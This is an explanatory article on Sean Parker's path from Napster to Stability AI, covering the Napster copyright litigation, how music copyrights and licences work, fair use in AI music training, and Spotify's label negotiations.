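# Sean Parker, Napster and Licensed AI Music at Stability AI

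## Background: Sean Parker, Stability AI and how music rights work

Sean Parker is an American entrepreneur who co-founded Napster, the service that in 1999 let people copy music files from one another's computers for free. Record companies sued Napster that December, and it shut down in 2001. Parker now helps direct Stability AI, a company that makes software for generating music, images and video. Its shareholders include the three largest record companies, Universal Music Group, Sony Music Group and Warner Music Group, known as the majors. All three now own labels that sued Napster.

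Stability AI says it trains its current music models with permission from rights holders, the people and companies that own or control the copyrights. In an October 2026 interview with The Information, a technology news site, Parker contrasted that policy with his past at Napster. Other developers have trained music models without permission and argue that US law allows it. Whether they are right depends partly on how music copyright works.

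### Sean Parker

Parker was nineteen when Napster launched. He later became the first president of Facebook and then an early investor in Spotify, the streaming service that pays for the music it plays. The Information's *Sean Parker Spreads the Gospel of AI Music* reports that he made the Spotify investment while at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm. He had therefore moved to the licensed side of the business long before he joined Stability AI. Parker had seen a copyright fight sink Napster and had seen Spotify grow by working with the big copyright owners. Complete Music Update's *Stability AI raises new finance, appoints Sean Parker as Chair* (2024) speculates that Stability AI's board may have wanted both experiences.

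Parker has also sought rights holders' agreement and apparently failed to get it. About a decade ago, he and Prem Akkaraju, a media executive, promoted the Screening Room, a service that would have let people watch new films at home for $50 on the day they opened in cinemas. James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, helped lead Hollywood's opposition. None of the major studios publicly announced a deal, and the company renamed itself SR Labs in 2020, according to Longreads' account of a WIRED article by Zoë Schiffer. Cameron now sits on Stability AI's board with Parker and Akkaraju.

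The company now called Napster has no connection with Stability AI. Infinite Reality bought Napster in 2025 for $207 million and took its name, according to Loynds's *Who Owns Napster?* (2026). Ernie Smith reports in Tedium's *WTF Is Up With Napster's AI Pivot?* (2026) that the company now sells AI "digital twins" of teachers.

### Stability AI and the 2024 rescue

Stability AI started in 2019, according to The Next Web (2024), and became well known in August 2022 with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The company let anyone download and run the model. Stability AI (2026) reports that people have downloaded Stable Diffusion models more than 350 million times. In the autumn of 2022, investors put $101 million into the company at a valuation of $1 billion.

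Downloads did not bring in enough money to cover the company's costs. In the first quarter of 2024 it took in less than $5 million and lost more than $30 million, and it owed close to $100 million to cloud computing providers and others, according to reporting by The Information cited by Khushi (2024) in *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports*. The founder and chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had left in March, after what Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, described as a revolt by investors and an exodus of staff. By May the company was talking to at least one possible buyer.

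On 25 June 2024, Stability AI (2024) announced a rescue investment from a group that included Parker, Akkaraju, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and several venture capital firms. It also made Akkaraju chief executive. He had previously run Weta Digital, a visual effects company where he and Parker had worked together. The announcement didn't include the amount invested. The usual figure of $80 million comes from the Wall Street Journal. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) repeated it, adding that the investors had reportedly persuaded suppliers to forgive more than $100 million of debt and $300 million of future spending commitments. If those numbers are right, the suppliers gave up about five times what the investors put in. Munger, Tolles & Olson, the law firm that represented Parker and Akkaraju, wrote in *Sean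 Parker and Prem Akkaraju Represented by MTO Corporate Team* (2024) that the deal would bring "new leadership and control".

Six months later Akkaraju told a Fortune conference that the company had no debt left and had "triple digit growth". Hays (2024) noted in *Stability AI's new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing* that he would not disclose revenue. This makes the growth hard to judge, because a company with sales of under $5 million a quarter can double them and still be small.

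Parker joined the board at the rescue as executive chairman, a chairman who also takes part in management, and he seems to still hold that title. When Stability AI (2026) announced the August 2026 funding round in which the majors bought their shares, it listed him among the directors as a former president of Facebook and did not mention the chair. However, Stability AI's *Meet our Board of Directors* lists him as "Executive Chairman" and already includes Thomas Laffont, a venture capitalist whose arrival the company announced that same month.

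Under its new management, Stability AI has narrowed its focus to tools for professionals in music, games and entertainment. It signed licensing agreements with Universal and Warner in late 2025, and in May 2026 it released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of music models that it says were trained on fully licensed data. Interspace Music's *Stability AI Secures $76 Million Series B With All Three Majors* describes this sequence.

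### The two copyrights in a song

A recorded song normally carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the music and any words) and one in the sound recording (one particular performance, as recorded). If ten singers record the same song, there are ten recordings of one composition. The composer and any lyricist are the composition's authors, and the recording's author is the performer, the producer or both. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* states that copyright in the recording is no substitute for copyright in the composition.

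Songwriters commonly transfer ownership of their compositions to a music publisher, or share it with one, and performers commonly transfer ownership of their recordings to a record company. The major record companies also own large publishing businesses, but they don't always publish the songs whose recordings they own. Universal, for example, may own a recording of a song that Sony publishes.

Both copyrights give the owner control over copying, distribution and new works based on the original, but they differ on public performance. For a recording, US law limits that right to digital transmissions such as streaming, so an ordinary American radio station pays for the composition but not the recording. Copyright begins as soon as someone writes the song down or records it. The owner of a US work must still register it before suing, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know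 about Copyright* explains, and the date of registration affects whether the owner can claim statutory damages. These damages require no proof of actual loss and fall within a range set by law for each work infringed, so the total for a large catalogue can be very large.

A licence is permission from a rights holder to use a work on agreed terms, usually for payment. It covers only the uses stated in it, so a licence to stream a recording does not permit putting the recording in a film or training a model on it. Someone who tries and fails to reach the rights holder still has no permission, because silence does not count as consent.

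Owners negotiate most licences and can refuse them, but there are exceptions. Since 2021, the Music Modernization Act has let US streaming services take a single blanket licence for compositions and pay through the Mechanical Licensing Collective. In 2025, the Copyright Office considered a compulsory licence of this kind for AI training, but only as one of several options.

Equity, a share in the ownership of a company, is separate from a licence. Sony owns part of Stability AI, but the only record companies that Stability AI's August 2026 announcement named as "strategic partners" were Universal and Warner. According to 24matins' *Stability AI se relance dans la musique avec Sean Parker aux manettes* (2026), all three majors licensed their catalogues for training.

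### What training on recordings involves

A generative model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) uses the function 2x + 5 as a small example. Changing its numbers to make it 4x + 7 gives a different output for the same input. A modern network has billions of weights, which start out random. The developer runs examples through the network, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the network should have learned patterns that hold for new cases as well as for the examples.

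A music model's training data consists of recordings with written descriptions. To train a diffusion model, the type Stable Diffusion is named after, the developer adds random noise to an example and trains the network to estimate the noise. A network that does this well can start with pure noise and a request, such as one for a slow piano waltz, and remove the noise in steps until a new piece remains. The finished model stores weights rather than recordings, although models can memorise some examples closely enough to reproduce them.

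Copyright applies earlier, because training on a recording requires copying it first. The Copyright Office concluded that developers who copy works for training data presumptively infringe, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025). "Presumptively" means that the copying infringes unless the developer has a defence.

In an invented example of how permissions are divided, Janet Pruitt writes "Tuesday Ferry" and assigns the composition to a publisher, Copperfield Songs. Dale Moss sings it for Redwing Records, which owns the recording under his contract.

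On a file-sharing service, one fan offers Moss's recording and a thousand others copy it. Each copy reproduces both the recording and the composition, so lawful sharing would require licences from both Redwing and Copperfield. But the fans do the copying on their own computers, so the service can argue that it copied nothing. The main question in the Napster case was whether such a service is still liable for helping fans copy music or for profiting from their copying.

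A streaming service can't make that reply, because it keeps the file on its own servers and plays it to subscribers. It negotiates with Redwing for the right to use the recording. It also needs the right to copy the composition, which the blanket licence provides, and the right to perform it publicly, which usually comes from a collecting society such as ASCAP or BMI.

An AI developer that wants "Tuesday Ferry" as training data copies the file when it collects it and again as it processes it. If it asks permission, it has to ask both Redwing and Copperfield, because neither can license the other's copyright. Copyright in a recording protects the actual recorded sounds, so a track generated by the model that only sounds like Moss does not infringe Redwing's copyright, but one that repeats Pruitt's melody or words may well infringe Copperfield's. Pruitt and Moss may have no say in any of this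 if their contracts leave licensing to the companies.

### The four fair use factors

The defence that AI developers rely on in the United States is fair use, a rule that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts judge each case on four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges consider whether the copier made something with a new purpose, which lawyers call a transformative use, or merely a replacement for the original. They also consider whether the use was commercial. The Copyright Office adds the question of whether the developer got its copies unlawfully.
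2. The nature of the work. Creative works, songs included, get stronger protection than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the copier took, and whether the purpose justified taking that much. Training generally uses whole recordings. How much of them ever reaches the public matters too.
4. The effect on the market for the work. This includes lost sales and lost licence fees. The Copyright Office also counts "market dilution", where generated music competes with human work in such volume that it hurts sales without copying any particular song.

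Courts have no formula for weighing the four factors, and a use can fail on one and still be fair. The fourth factor makes Stability AI's contracts somewhat relevant to other companies' lawsuits, because the more developers pay for training licences, the easier it is for a record company to argue that unlicensed training costs it income. The Copyright Office's views may persuade judges but do not bind them.

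### Chronology

- June 1999: Shawn Fanning and Sean Parker launch Napster.
- December 1999: Record companies sue Napster in federal court in California.
- February 2001: A federal appeals court largely sides with the record companies.
- July 2001: Napster shuts down its file-sharing service.
- June 2002: Napster files for bankruptcy.
- 2004: Parker becomes the first president of Facebook.
- 2010: Founders Fund, with Parker as a partner, invests in Spotify.
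- 2019: Stability AI begins.
- August 2022: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion.
- 2023: Getty Images sues Stability AI over the training of its image models.
- September 2023: Stability AI launches its first music generator, Stable Audio.
- November 2023: Ed Newton-Rex, its head of audio, resigns over its claim that training is fair use.
- March 2024: Emad Mostaque leaves Stability AI.
- 24 June 2024: The majors sue Suno and Udio, two developers of AI music generators.
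- 25 June 2024: Parker's group rescues Stability AI, and Akkaraju becomes chief executive.
- September 2024: James Cameron joins Stability AI's board.
- 2025: Infinite Reality buys the Napster name.
- May 2025: The US Copyright Office publishes its report on AI training.
- Late 2025: Stability AI signs agreements with Universal and Warner.
- October and November 2025: Universal settles with Udio, and Warner settles with Udio and Suno.
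- May 2026: Stability AI releases Stable Audio 3.0.
- 25 August 2026: Stability AI announces that all three majors have bought shares.
- October 2026: The Information publishes its interview with Parker.

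## The Napster lawsuits, 1999 to 2002

Napster never went to a full trial. The rulings that shut it down were on a request for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the disputed activity while a case continues, so the judges decided only which side would probably win. Some of Napster's defences were still undecided when it closed.

### How a song got from one user to another

New users downloaded Napster's free MusicShare program and chose a user name and password. They shared music as MP3 files, a compressed format that made songs small enough to send over the internet. Beezer (2001), in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, the appeal decision, described the steps that followed. For "Tuesday Ferry", the invented song recorded by Dale Moss, they would have been these:

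1. A fan who has the song on her computer logs on. The program checks that the file is a proper MP3 and sends its name, but not the music, to Napster's servers.
2. The servers add the name to an index of the files on the computers of people who are logged on at that moment. When she logs off, the name disappears.
3. A second fan types "Dale Moss" into the search form. The server compares those words with the file names in the index and returns a list of matches.
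4. He picks her file. The server finds her computer's internet address and passes it to his computer.
5. His computer connects to hers and copies the song. He can keep the copy for good and offer it to others in turn.

Napster's servers held only the list of names. But Marilyn Patel, the federal judge in San Francisco who heard the case, found in her *DMCA Ruling* of May 2000 that users' computers could not have connected to each other without those servers.

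The index also made it hard for Napster to compare itself with Sony. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for customers who taped television programmes on its Betamax video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. But Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale. Napster's users used its servers for every search, and the company could read the names of the files on offer and cut off the people offering them. Nobody had that power over Gnutella, a rival program without a central index.

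### Who sued

On 6 December 1999, A&M Records and seventeen other record companies sued Napster for contributory infringement (knowingly helping others infringe) and vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement that one could have stopped). They also brought claims under California law. Both kinds of infringement require someone else to infringe directly, so the companies first had to show that Napster's users were infringing copyright directly.

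Ingram Olkin, a Stanford statistician working for the record companies, sampled 1,150 files from Napster and found that 87% belonged to the plaintiffs or other copyright holders. A lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade body, counted 834 of the files, or 73%, as the plaintiffs' own. Only three files in the sample were clearly shared without any objection from the owner. Patel (2000), in *A & M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.*, accepted these figures, and Napster did not contest on appeal that the companies had made a basic case against its users. Users infringed the right of distribution by offering songs and the right of reproduction by downloading them.

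The eighteen companies belonged to five groups, which have since become three. Sony merged its record business with BMG's in 2004 and later bought out its partner. Universal bought EMI's record business in 2012 and kept the two labels that had sued Napster.

| Group in 2000 | Plaintiffs | Owner now |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | A&M, Geffen, Interscope, Island, MCA, Motown, PolyGram, Universal Records | Universal |
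| Warner | Atlantic, Elektra, Sire, Warner Bros. Records | Warner |
| BMG | Arista, BMG Music (RCA), LaFace | Sony |
| EMI | Capitol, Virgin Records America | Universal |
| Sony | Sony Music Entertainment | Sony |

Universal has therefore ended up with ten of the eighteen plaintiffs or their catalogues, and Sony and Warner with four each.

On 7 January 2000, the songwriters Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller and the publisher Frank Music sued Napster to defend their own copyrights, on behalf of music publishers generally. They also sued Eileen Richardson, Napster's first chief executive, personally. In *Ashes to ashes, peer to peer*, an oral history of the company (Nieva, 2013), she said she had just bought a house and was afraid of losing it. The parties agreed to drop the claims against her in May 2000.

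Metallica sued Napster separately in April 2000, and the rapper and producer Dr. Dre followed later that month. Metallica's drummer, Lars Ulrich, oversaw the delivery of thirteen boxes of evidence to Napster's offices, according to The Quietus' *How The Music Industry Took On Napster And (Not Everyone) Lost*. In July he told Congress that Napster "never sought our permission". The lack of permission seems to have been his real objection, since he testified in the record companies' case that he had not minded fans taping Metallica's concerts and sharing the tapes on Napster. Other musicians disagreed with him, including Chuck D of Public Enemy, who defended Napster as a new kind of radio. Metallica and Dr. Dre both settled in July 2001.

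### The injunction and the appeal

Patel granted the injunction on 26 July 2000 and gave Napster until midnight on 28 July to comply. Her order covered every song the plaintiffs owned, including those not listed in the lawsuit, and made Napster responsible for keeping them off the system. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on 28 July, and Napster ran for almost another year.

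The Ninth Circuit ruled on 12 February 2001 (239 F.3d 1004). Its three judges agreed with Patel that the record companies would probably prove both contributory and vicarious infringement, but found her order too broad. Napster would have to block the companies' songs only after they told it which ones were on the system, and it would have to police the system as far as its design allowed.

### What Napster knew

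Contributory infringement requires knowledge of the infringement, and some of the evidence that Napster had it came from Parker. In an early planning document he wrote that Napster needed to stay ignorant of users' real names and internet addresses "since they are exchanging pirated music". He expected bargaining power with the RIAA because "we are not just making pirated music available but also pushing demand". He thought Napster might end up "usurping the record industry as we know it", but for now should be "wooing the industry before we try to undermine it". Patel concluded that unauthorised copying had been central to the company's strategy from the start.

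Jeff Knowles, who represented the music publishers, described the document to Nieva as "essentially a confession". Napster's lawyer Laurence Pulgram remembered the day it surfaced as a dark one and pointed out how young its authors were. The record companies' lawyer, Russell Frackman, gave Nieva a longer version of the sentence about piracy, in which Parker proposed that users describe their musical tastes without attaching a name or address that "might endanger them". So Parker was thinking about protecting users from the law as well as keeping Napster ignorant. This hardly helped Napster, because it still showed that a founder believed users were trading pirated music.

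The other main evidence was the RIAA's notice to Napster of more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said it had cut off the users who offered them, but the songs were still available.

The two courts required different levels of knowledge. Patel thought it was enough that Napster knew in general what its users were doing. Under Beezer's stricter test, the operator of a computer system is liable only if it learns of specific infringing material and fails to remove it, not merely because the system makes infringement possible. Beezer cited both Parker's document and the notice, but the notice was probably the better evidence under his test because it identified particular files, which the quoted parts of the document do not.

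Patel also found that Napster should have known about the infringement, regardless of what it actually knew. Some of its executives had worked in the record industry, and the company understood intellectual property well enough to sue the rock band The Offspring for copying its logo. Executives had also downloaded copyrighted songs themselves. Richardson said she had told the press that Napster was not about known artists like Madonna, and lawyers later found about five Madonna files on her computer.

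### What Napster could have stopped

Vicarious infringement doesn't depend on knowledge in the same way. The record companies had to show that Napster could supervise its users and had a direct financial interest in what they did. Napster had no revenue in 2000, but it planned to make money later from its users, who were drawn by popular songs. It had reserved the right to close any account for any reason, and Beezer wrote that a company with such a right must use it "to its fullest extent".

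Beezer limited this duty to the index, because Napster had no way to examine the music inside the files. Napster objected that the file names were unreliable, because users typed them and often misspelled them. Beezer answered that the names had to be roughly right, or nobody could have found anything, and that the record companies and Napster could search for infringing songs just as well as the users could.

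The digital rights group EFF (2001) warned that a duty like this would lead to over-policing and block lawfully shared music. The concern has some merit. Different artists use the same song titles, and different recordings of one song can carry different permissions, as Napster's own expert had told Patel. A filter broad enough to catch every misspelling of "Tuesday Ferry" would also catch an unsigned band's unrelated song with the same title.

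### The defences

Napster's main defence was that its users were making fair use of the music. The second and third fair use factors counted against them because the songs were creative works and users copied them whole. On the first factor, both courts held that converting a song to MP3 adds nothing new to it. AI developers say their own copying differs on this point. The courts also treated the copying as commercial, even though no money changed hands, because users were getting for free what they would normally have to buy and were sending files to strangers.

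Napster then argued that three specific uses were fair. The first was sampling, or trying a song before buying it. Its expert Peter Fader reported that about 28% of Napster users said they had bought more music since they started using it. Patel found his report unreliable, partly because he had barely supervised the survey. The record companies' expert, Deborah Jay, found that 21% of the college students she surveyed used Napster to help decide what to buy. But samples on shops' websites lasted thirty to sixty seconds and earned royalties, and the record companies' free downloads usually stopped working after a while, whereas Napster users kept the whole song. Both courts added that higher CD sales would not have taken away the owners' right to charge for downloads.

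The same experts disagreed about "space-shifting", or using Napster to access music that users already owned on CD. Fader said that 70% of users did this at least sometimes. Jay found that about half of her students had owned fewer than a tenth of the songs they downloaded. Patel doubted that the practice made much sense. Somebody who wanted her own music at the office would have to log on at home, leave the computer running, travel to work and log on again, and in the meantime many strangers might have copied the file. Copying by strangers was also the legal problem. Earlier cases had allowed people to record television for later viewing or to move songs to a portable player, but only the owner of the copy could use it, whereas on Napster millions of other people could use it too.

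The record companies did not object to authorised distribution, in which musicians chose to give their songs away on Napster, and they did not ask the court to stop it. But little of the music on Napster was shared this way. An early version of Napster's website had promised users that they would not have to wade through "page after page of unknown artists". Napster launched the website for its New Artist Program in April 2000, four months after the first lawsuit, and its list of new artists included Britney Spears and Nirvana. After the plaintiffs' researchers removed the established acts, they found only fourteen files by eleven new artists in Olkin's sample of 1,150.

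Napster also cited the lawful files to claim the protection that Sony had won for its video recorders, and the Ninth Circuit partly agreed. Beezer held that Patel should have considered what the system was capable of as well as how people were using it. He said the court could not assume that Napster knew of infringement just because people could misuse its technology. But Napster did know about specific infringing files, and the Sony rule offered little help to a company with that knowledge. The rule was no defence to vicarious infringement.

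The defence that came closest to surviving was the safe harbour, a set of rules in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 that protects internet services from liability for what their users do, on certain conditions. Patel refused in May 2000 to treat Napster as a mere conduit for other people's files. Three months later she also rejected the protection for search tools and directories, because that part of the law excludes services that know about the infringement. The Ninth Circuit would not go so far. It thought the law might protect some companies that were otherwise liable for helping infringers, and it left three questions for the trial:

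- whether Napster was the kind of service that the law covers
- whether copyright owners had to send an official notice before Napster counted as knowing about a file
- whether Napster had adopted a proper copyright policy early enough.

No court answered these questions for Napster. But the Ninth Circuit allowed an injunction because it thought the record companies had raised serious doubts and would suffer more from delay than Napster would from the injunction.

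Several of Napster's other arguments failed in both the trial and appeals courts. The Audio Home Recording Act protects people who make private recordings on certain devices, but a computer isn't one of them. Napster also said the record companies had given up their rights by encouraging the spread of MP3s, but the courts found that the companies had only looked for partners to sell downloads. The companies had not given implied permission either, since the RIAA had told Napster it objected. The courts saw no sign that the companies were using copyright to control anything beyond their own works, and they held that freedom of speech does not protect copying that is neither licensed nor fair use.

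Finally, Napster asked the court to set a royalty and let the service continue. Beezer called this an "easy out" because it would let Napster choose whether to pay or close, while the record companies could neither refuse it a license nor negotiate the terms. He also thought Congress had probably meant to limit compulsory royalties to a few specific situations. After the ruling, Napster could keep offering the plaintiffs' music only with their permission.

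### Harm to the market for paid downloads

On the fourth fair use factor, the courts found two kinds of harm to the market, one of which was lost CD sales to college students. In Jay's survey, 41% of the students gave answers that stated or suggested that Napster replaced CD purchases. Michael Fine, who ran the sales-tracking company Soundscan, found that sales had fallen in shops near colleges while they grew nationally. But sales fell more sharply near colleges that had banned Napster than near colleges in general. Perhaps those colleges had banned it because their students used it most, but his figures don't show whether that was the reason. Patel acknowledged flaws in both studies and used Fine's only as support for Jay's.

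The other harm was to paid downloads, a market that had barely begun. BMG had been exploring it since 1996 and had put just over twenty tracks on sale. Sony was selling singles through its own websites and about thirty-five other shops. Universal had spent millions of dollars on a system it planned to open in summer 2000, and Warner expected to offer hundreds of recordings by the end of the year. All forty-nine songs for sale on Sony's website were free on Napster. Patel found that people with that choice would probably pick Napster, and that using it was leading them to expect free music.

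Robert Hall, an economist working for Napster, argued that the record companies could still charge a high price for music after a period when it had been free. Patel pointed out that he had also predicted that users would move to other free services if Napster closed, in which case they might not go back to paying. She conceded that closing Napster would not solve the whole problem, but did not think other people's infringement excused Napster's.

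The Ninth Circuit agreed with her and held that copyright owners have a right to develop a new market even if the old one is unharmed. The legal point is fairly solid, but the economic one was a forecast made when the companies had little to sell online. The licensed services that followed Napster are a better test of that forecast.

### The licence talks

Napster had no licence from any of the plaintiffs when they sued. Jay Samit, then an executive at EMI, told Nieva that Parker and Shawn Fanning had visited him with no plan to pay anybody. He asked them to come back when they had one, and they never did. Elizabeth Brooks, who ran Napster's marketing, remembered another obstacle. She recalled the labels saying frankly that they would not risk their business with record shops such as Tower Records.

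The talks became more serious in 2000. In May the venture capital firm Hummer Winblad paid $13 million for a fifth of Napster, and Hank Barry, a partner at the firm, replaced Richardson as chief executive. Barry negotiated mainly with Edgar Bronfman, who spoke for the labels. Hilary Rosen, then head of the RIAA, later said that Barry had come close to a licensing deal but that it was almost too late by the time he arrived. Pulgram thought the record companies had never been willing to consider terms Napster could accept.

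On 31 October 2000 Bertelsmann, the German media group that owned the plaintiff BMG, announced an alliance with Napster to turn it into a paid service. Nieva gives the first loan as a reported $20 million, while IT World Canada reported an investment of $50 million. Bertelsmann eventually lent $85 million, which it could convert into equity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Napster lawsuits near resolution*. BMG stayed in the lawsuit for the time being. Stereophile's *Doing a Daring Deal With the Devil?* reported that the independent label TVT Records dropped its claims and joined the alliance.

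Thomas Middelhoff, Bertelsmann's chief executive, had expected the other big record companies to follow. He told Nieva that it became a power game, with Universal insisting on the largest share because it was the largest record company. Rosen said the others were furious and that she knew at once they would never license Napster. The alliance meant that any licence they gave Napster would also help Bertelsmann, a competitor.

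Eight days after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, Napster publicly announced the proposal it had been making privately to the labels for six months. Napster (2001) offered $1 billion over five years for non-exclusive licences. The major labels would get $150 million a year and independent labels and artists $50 million, divided according to how often people transferred their files. The money would come from subscriptions, with a basic plan for a limited number of transfers at $2.95 to $4.95 a month and an unlimited plan at $5.95 to $9.95.

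Salon (2001) noted that Napster did not have $1 billion and was relying on future subscribers and Bertelsmann. Subscriptions could still conceivably have brought in $200 million a year, before covering any other costs. At the basic prices, that required 3.4 to 5.7 million subscribers, or roughly 7 to 11% of the 50 million users Napster was thought to have. Nobody knew whether that many people would pay for something they had been getting free when other free services were easily available.

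The record companies refused within a day or so. Sony said that $150 million a year made no sense for a $40 billion industry and that Napster had not explained how it would prevent unauthorised trading, according to CBS News' *Napster Settlement Offer Rejected*. EMI said it would be interested in a convincing business model. Several companies disliked hearing the offer at a press conference. Rosen accused Napster of combining a publicity campaign with "delay tactics" in court, according to Streaming Media's *Napster Offers Record Industry $1bn Through Subscription Model*. The industry's international body, the IFPI, told the legal news service Out-Law that Napster should obey the courts first and discuss licences afterwards. Out-Law also reported that the sum was probably a fraction of what the companies thought Napster already owed them.

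Barry had worried about this. He told Nieva that the labels were civil about his proposals in private but said in public that Napster had no business plan, so he wanted to show everyone the plan. He had opposed putting a billion-dollar figure on it because he expected people to talk about nothing else. Napster was also in a weak bargaining position by then because it had just lost its appeal, and the labels could expect to shut it down without paying or accepting anything.

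### The filter, the shutdown and the bankruptcy

Patel issued a narrower injunction in March 2001. The *Summary of the Ninth Circuit's Decision* explains that the injunction followed the Ninth Circuit in dividing the work of identifying infringing songs between the two sides. The record companies sent lists, and Napster had to block the songs on them.

Napster's engineers first said this was impossible, but Edward Kessler, who led them, then worked out a method. Napster hired about fifty temporary workers to search for each listed song and record every spelling they found. It also got lists of common misspellings from Gracenote, a company with a large music database. The Norwegian band A-ha was especially hard to filter because users wrote its name with and without the hyphen, the space and the capital letters. Some users still found ways around the filter.

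Napster stopped all file sharing in July 2001. Kessler told Nieva that he could get the filter very close but could not guarantee that no infringing file would get through, and he understood the court to require that guarantee. Patel then ordered the service to stay offline until the filter worked completely, and the Ninth Circuit upheld her in March 2002. This standard is hard to reconcile with the court's own remark a year earlier that policing file names was "not an exact science".

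The paid service never opened to the public. Ali Aydar, another senior engineer, said his team had built it while managers promised the licences would come. He said the labels were not willing to license anything called Napster. The company filed for bankruptcy in June 2002. Bertelsmann tried to buy it on condition that it would not take on Napster's copyright liability, according to *Napster*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business teaching case. Preferred shareholders would have recovered their money under the offer, and Fanning would have received nothing. A court blocked the sale because of conflicts of interest. By about September Napster had one employee left, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Music Labels Seek Piracy Payback*. The software company Roxio bought what remained and used the name for a subscription service.

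Bertelsmann's legal troubles lasted longer. EMI and Universal sued it for keeping Napster running, arguing that Bertelsmann had effectively controlled Napster in its last months and so had helped users infringe copyright.

### When Parker left

Parker missed most of this, though he gave the court a written statement supporting the New Artist Program and testified under oath in a deposition before the hearing. Nieva reports that he left Napster soon after the deposition but does not give a date. He probably left in the summer or autumn of 2000, since he was still appearing in public with Fanning that May and Patel quoted the deposition in August.

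The reason is less clear. Inventors Digest's *Unveiled 20 years ago, Napster was a brief but powerful music innovation* says Napster forced him out amid controversy over a memo in which he allegedly called its users "pirates". The passages Patel quoted refer to "pirated music", not "pirates", but the timing fits. None of the colleagues Nieva interviewed gave a reason, and Parker did not respond to interview requests. At a conference in 2011 he blamed Napster's failure on its hiring, saying he and Fanning had been too young to tell competent executives from people who merely sounded experienced.

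If the dates are right, Parker had little or no part in the Bertelsmann alliance and left Napster before the billion-dollar offer. He dealt with the record companies earlier, when Napster was growing without licences and he was writing about wooing the industry before undermining it.

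## Parker's case for asking permission first

In an October 2026 interview with The Information, Parker said that the music industry had first known him as an "outlaw renegade". Only subscribers can read the full interview, and its public summary quotes only those two words from him.

The French news site 24matins also described Parker's views on 4 October, without quoting him. It reported that he accepts that asking for forgiveness afterwards went rather badly the first time, promises to work within the rules now, and wants Stability AI to make the standard tools for music professionals. The site did not say where he had made these remarks. The date and subject suggest that it was summarising The Information's interview, but the wording is the journalist's, and Parker may have put the point about forgiveness more strongly or more mildly. Neither text reports whether he thinks Napster was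 wrong or only thinks that it lost.

Mark Lemley, who directs a law and technology programme at Stanford, had already told the Washington Post in 2025 that Napster embodied the saying about forgiveness and permission, according to Slashdot's *How Napster Inspired a Generation of Rule-Breaking Entrepreneurs*. Lemley said the approach had worked out badly for Napster and many others that faced lawsuits, but very well for everybody else, eventually including the music business. Parker's reported remark covers only the bad outcome for those who were sued.

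Stability AI was already asking permission for music before Parker joined in June 2024. Complete Music Update noted at the time that the company had trained Stable Audio, its music generator, on licensed music, although it took a different view of its copyright obligations in general. The agreements with the major labels came after Parker joined, and his years with Spotify are the main reason to think he knew how to get them.

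### Getting Spotify into the United States

In 2009, Parker emailed Daniel Ek, a co-founder of Spotify, which was then a young Swedish company. The Next Web's *You have to see this email from Sean Parker in 2009* (2011) quotes the opening, in which Parker praised the product and told Ek that Mark Zuckerberg liked it too.

In *Q&A*, a Fortune interview, Parker told Leaf (2018) that he and Ek then met in New York, where Ek asked whether he really wanted to go through it all again with the same industry. Parker thought he could, because by then he knew most of the record company executives and understood them much better. In October 2010, Hits Daily Double's *Sean Parker Does Spotify* reported that he had invested nearly $15 million for 5% of Spotify, which would have valued the company at about $300 million. Parker was a partner at Founders Fund at the time, and he stayed on Spotify's board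 for seven years.

The company already had 10 million users in Europe, more than half a million of them paying, according to CBS News' *Sean Parker*. It could not open in the United States without American licences. Parker told a conference in October 2010 that it might launch there by the end of the year. The following March it still had no agreement with Universal or Warner, and it did not open in the United States until July 2011. Parker later called this a two-year negotiation.

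Parker told Leaf that the work meant going to the record companies' offices day after day and winning over the whole digital music team as well as the chief executive. He had to think of ways to make them feel safe about the deal and not look foolish for signing it. At one point he pitched to the board of a French conglomerate that had to approve the agreement. He did not name it, but Vivendi owned Universal at the time. He compared the process to a video game in which each boss is bigger than the last. He also said that Spotify had to know which parts of its product it could give up.

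The interview gives only Parker's side, and he spoke a month after Spotify's shares started trading, when everyone involved looked good. But he didn't claim all the credit, saying that Spotify had a large team for dealing with the labels and that after a certain point he only helped occasionally through people he knew.

At the October 2010 conference, Parker said the war on piracy was a failure, and estimated that people had downloaded between 4 and 10 trillion songs illegally and 4 billion legally. The first figure is probably much too high. About two billion people were online that year, so even the low end would mean some 2,000 pirated songs for each of them. But Parker's argument for his plan didn't depend on the exact number. He concluded that if people could get any song free, a paid service had to be more convenient than piracy, and suing them would not make paying more convenient.

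Spotify would therefore let people stream anything on a desktop computer without paying. They would build a library far larger than they could have bought, and Parker expected them to get "addicted to it". To take the music with them on a phone, they would have to subscribe. "We've got you by the balls," he told the audience, referring to listeners rather than record companies. Some listeners took it badly, as the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Sean Parker Talks Limitations; Users Scream Extortion* (2010) shows.

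### The labels' shares in Spotify

Besides the promise of subscribers, the record companies already owned part of Spotify before Parker wrote to Ek. In 2008, four record companies and Merlin, which negotiates digital licences for independent labels, bought 18% of Spotify for €8,804.40, or two and a half cents a share. Music Business Worldwide's *Here's exactly how many shares the major labels and Merlin bought* takes these figures from a company filing in Luxembourg, where Spotify had its registered office.

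| Shareholder | Shares in 2008 | Stake in 2008 | What happened by May 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG | 117,392 | 6% | Bought more shares, then sold half its holding for about $750 million |
| Universal | 97,827 | 5% | Still held an estimated 3.5%, including EMI's shares, worth about $1 billion |
| Warner | 78,261 | 4% | Sold about three-quarters for about $400 million |
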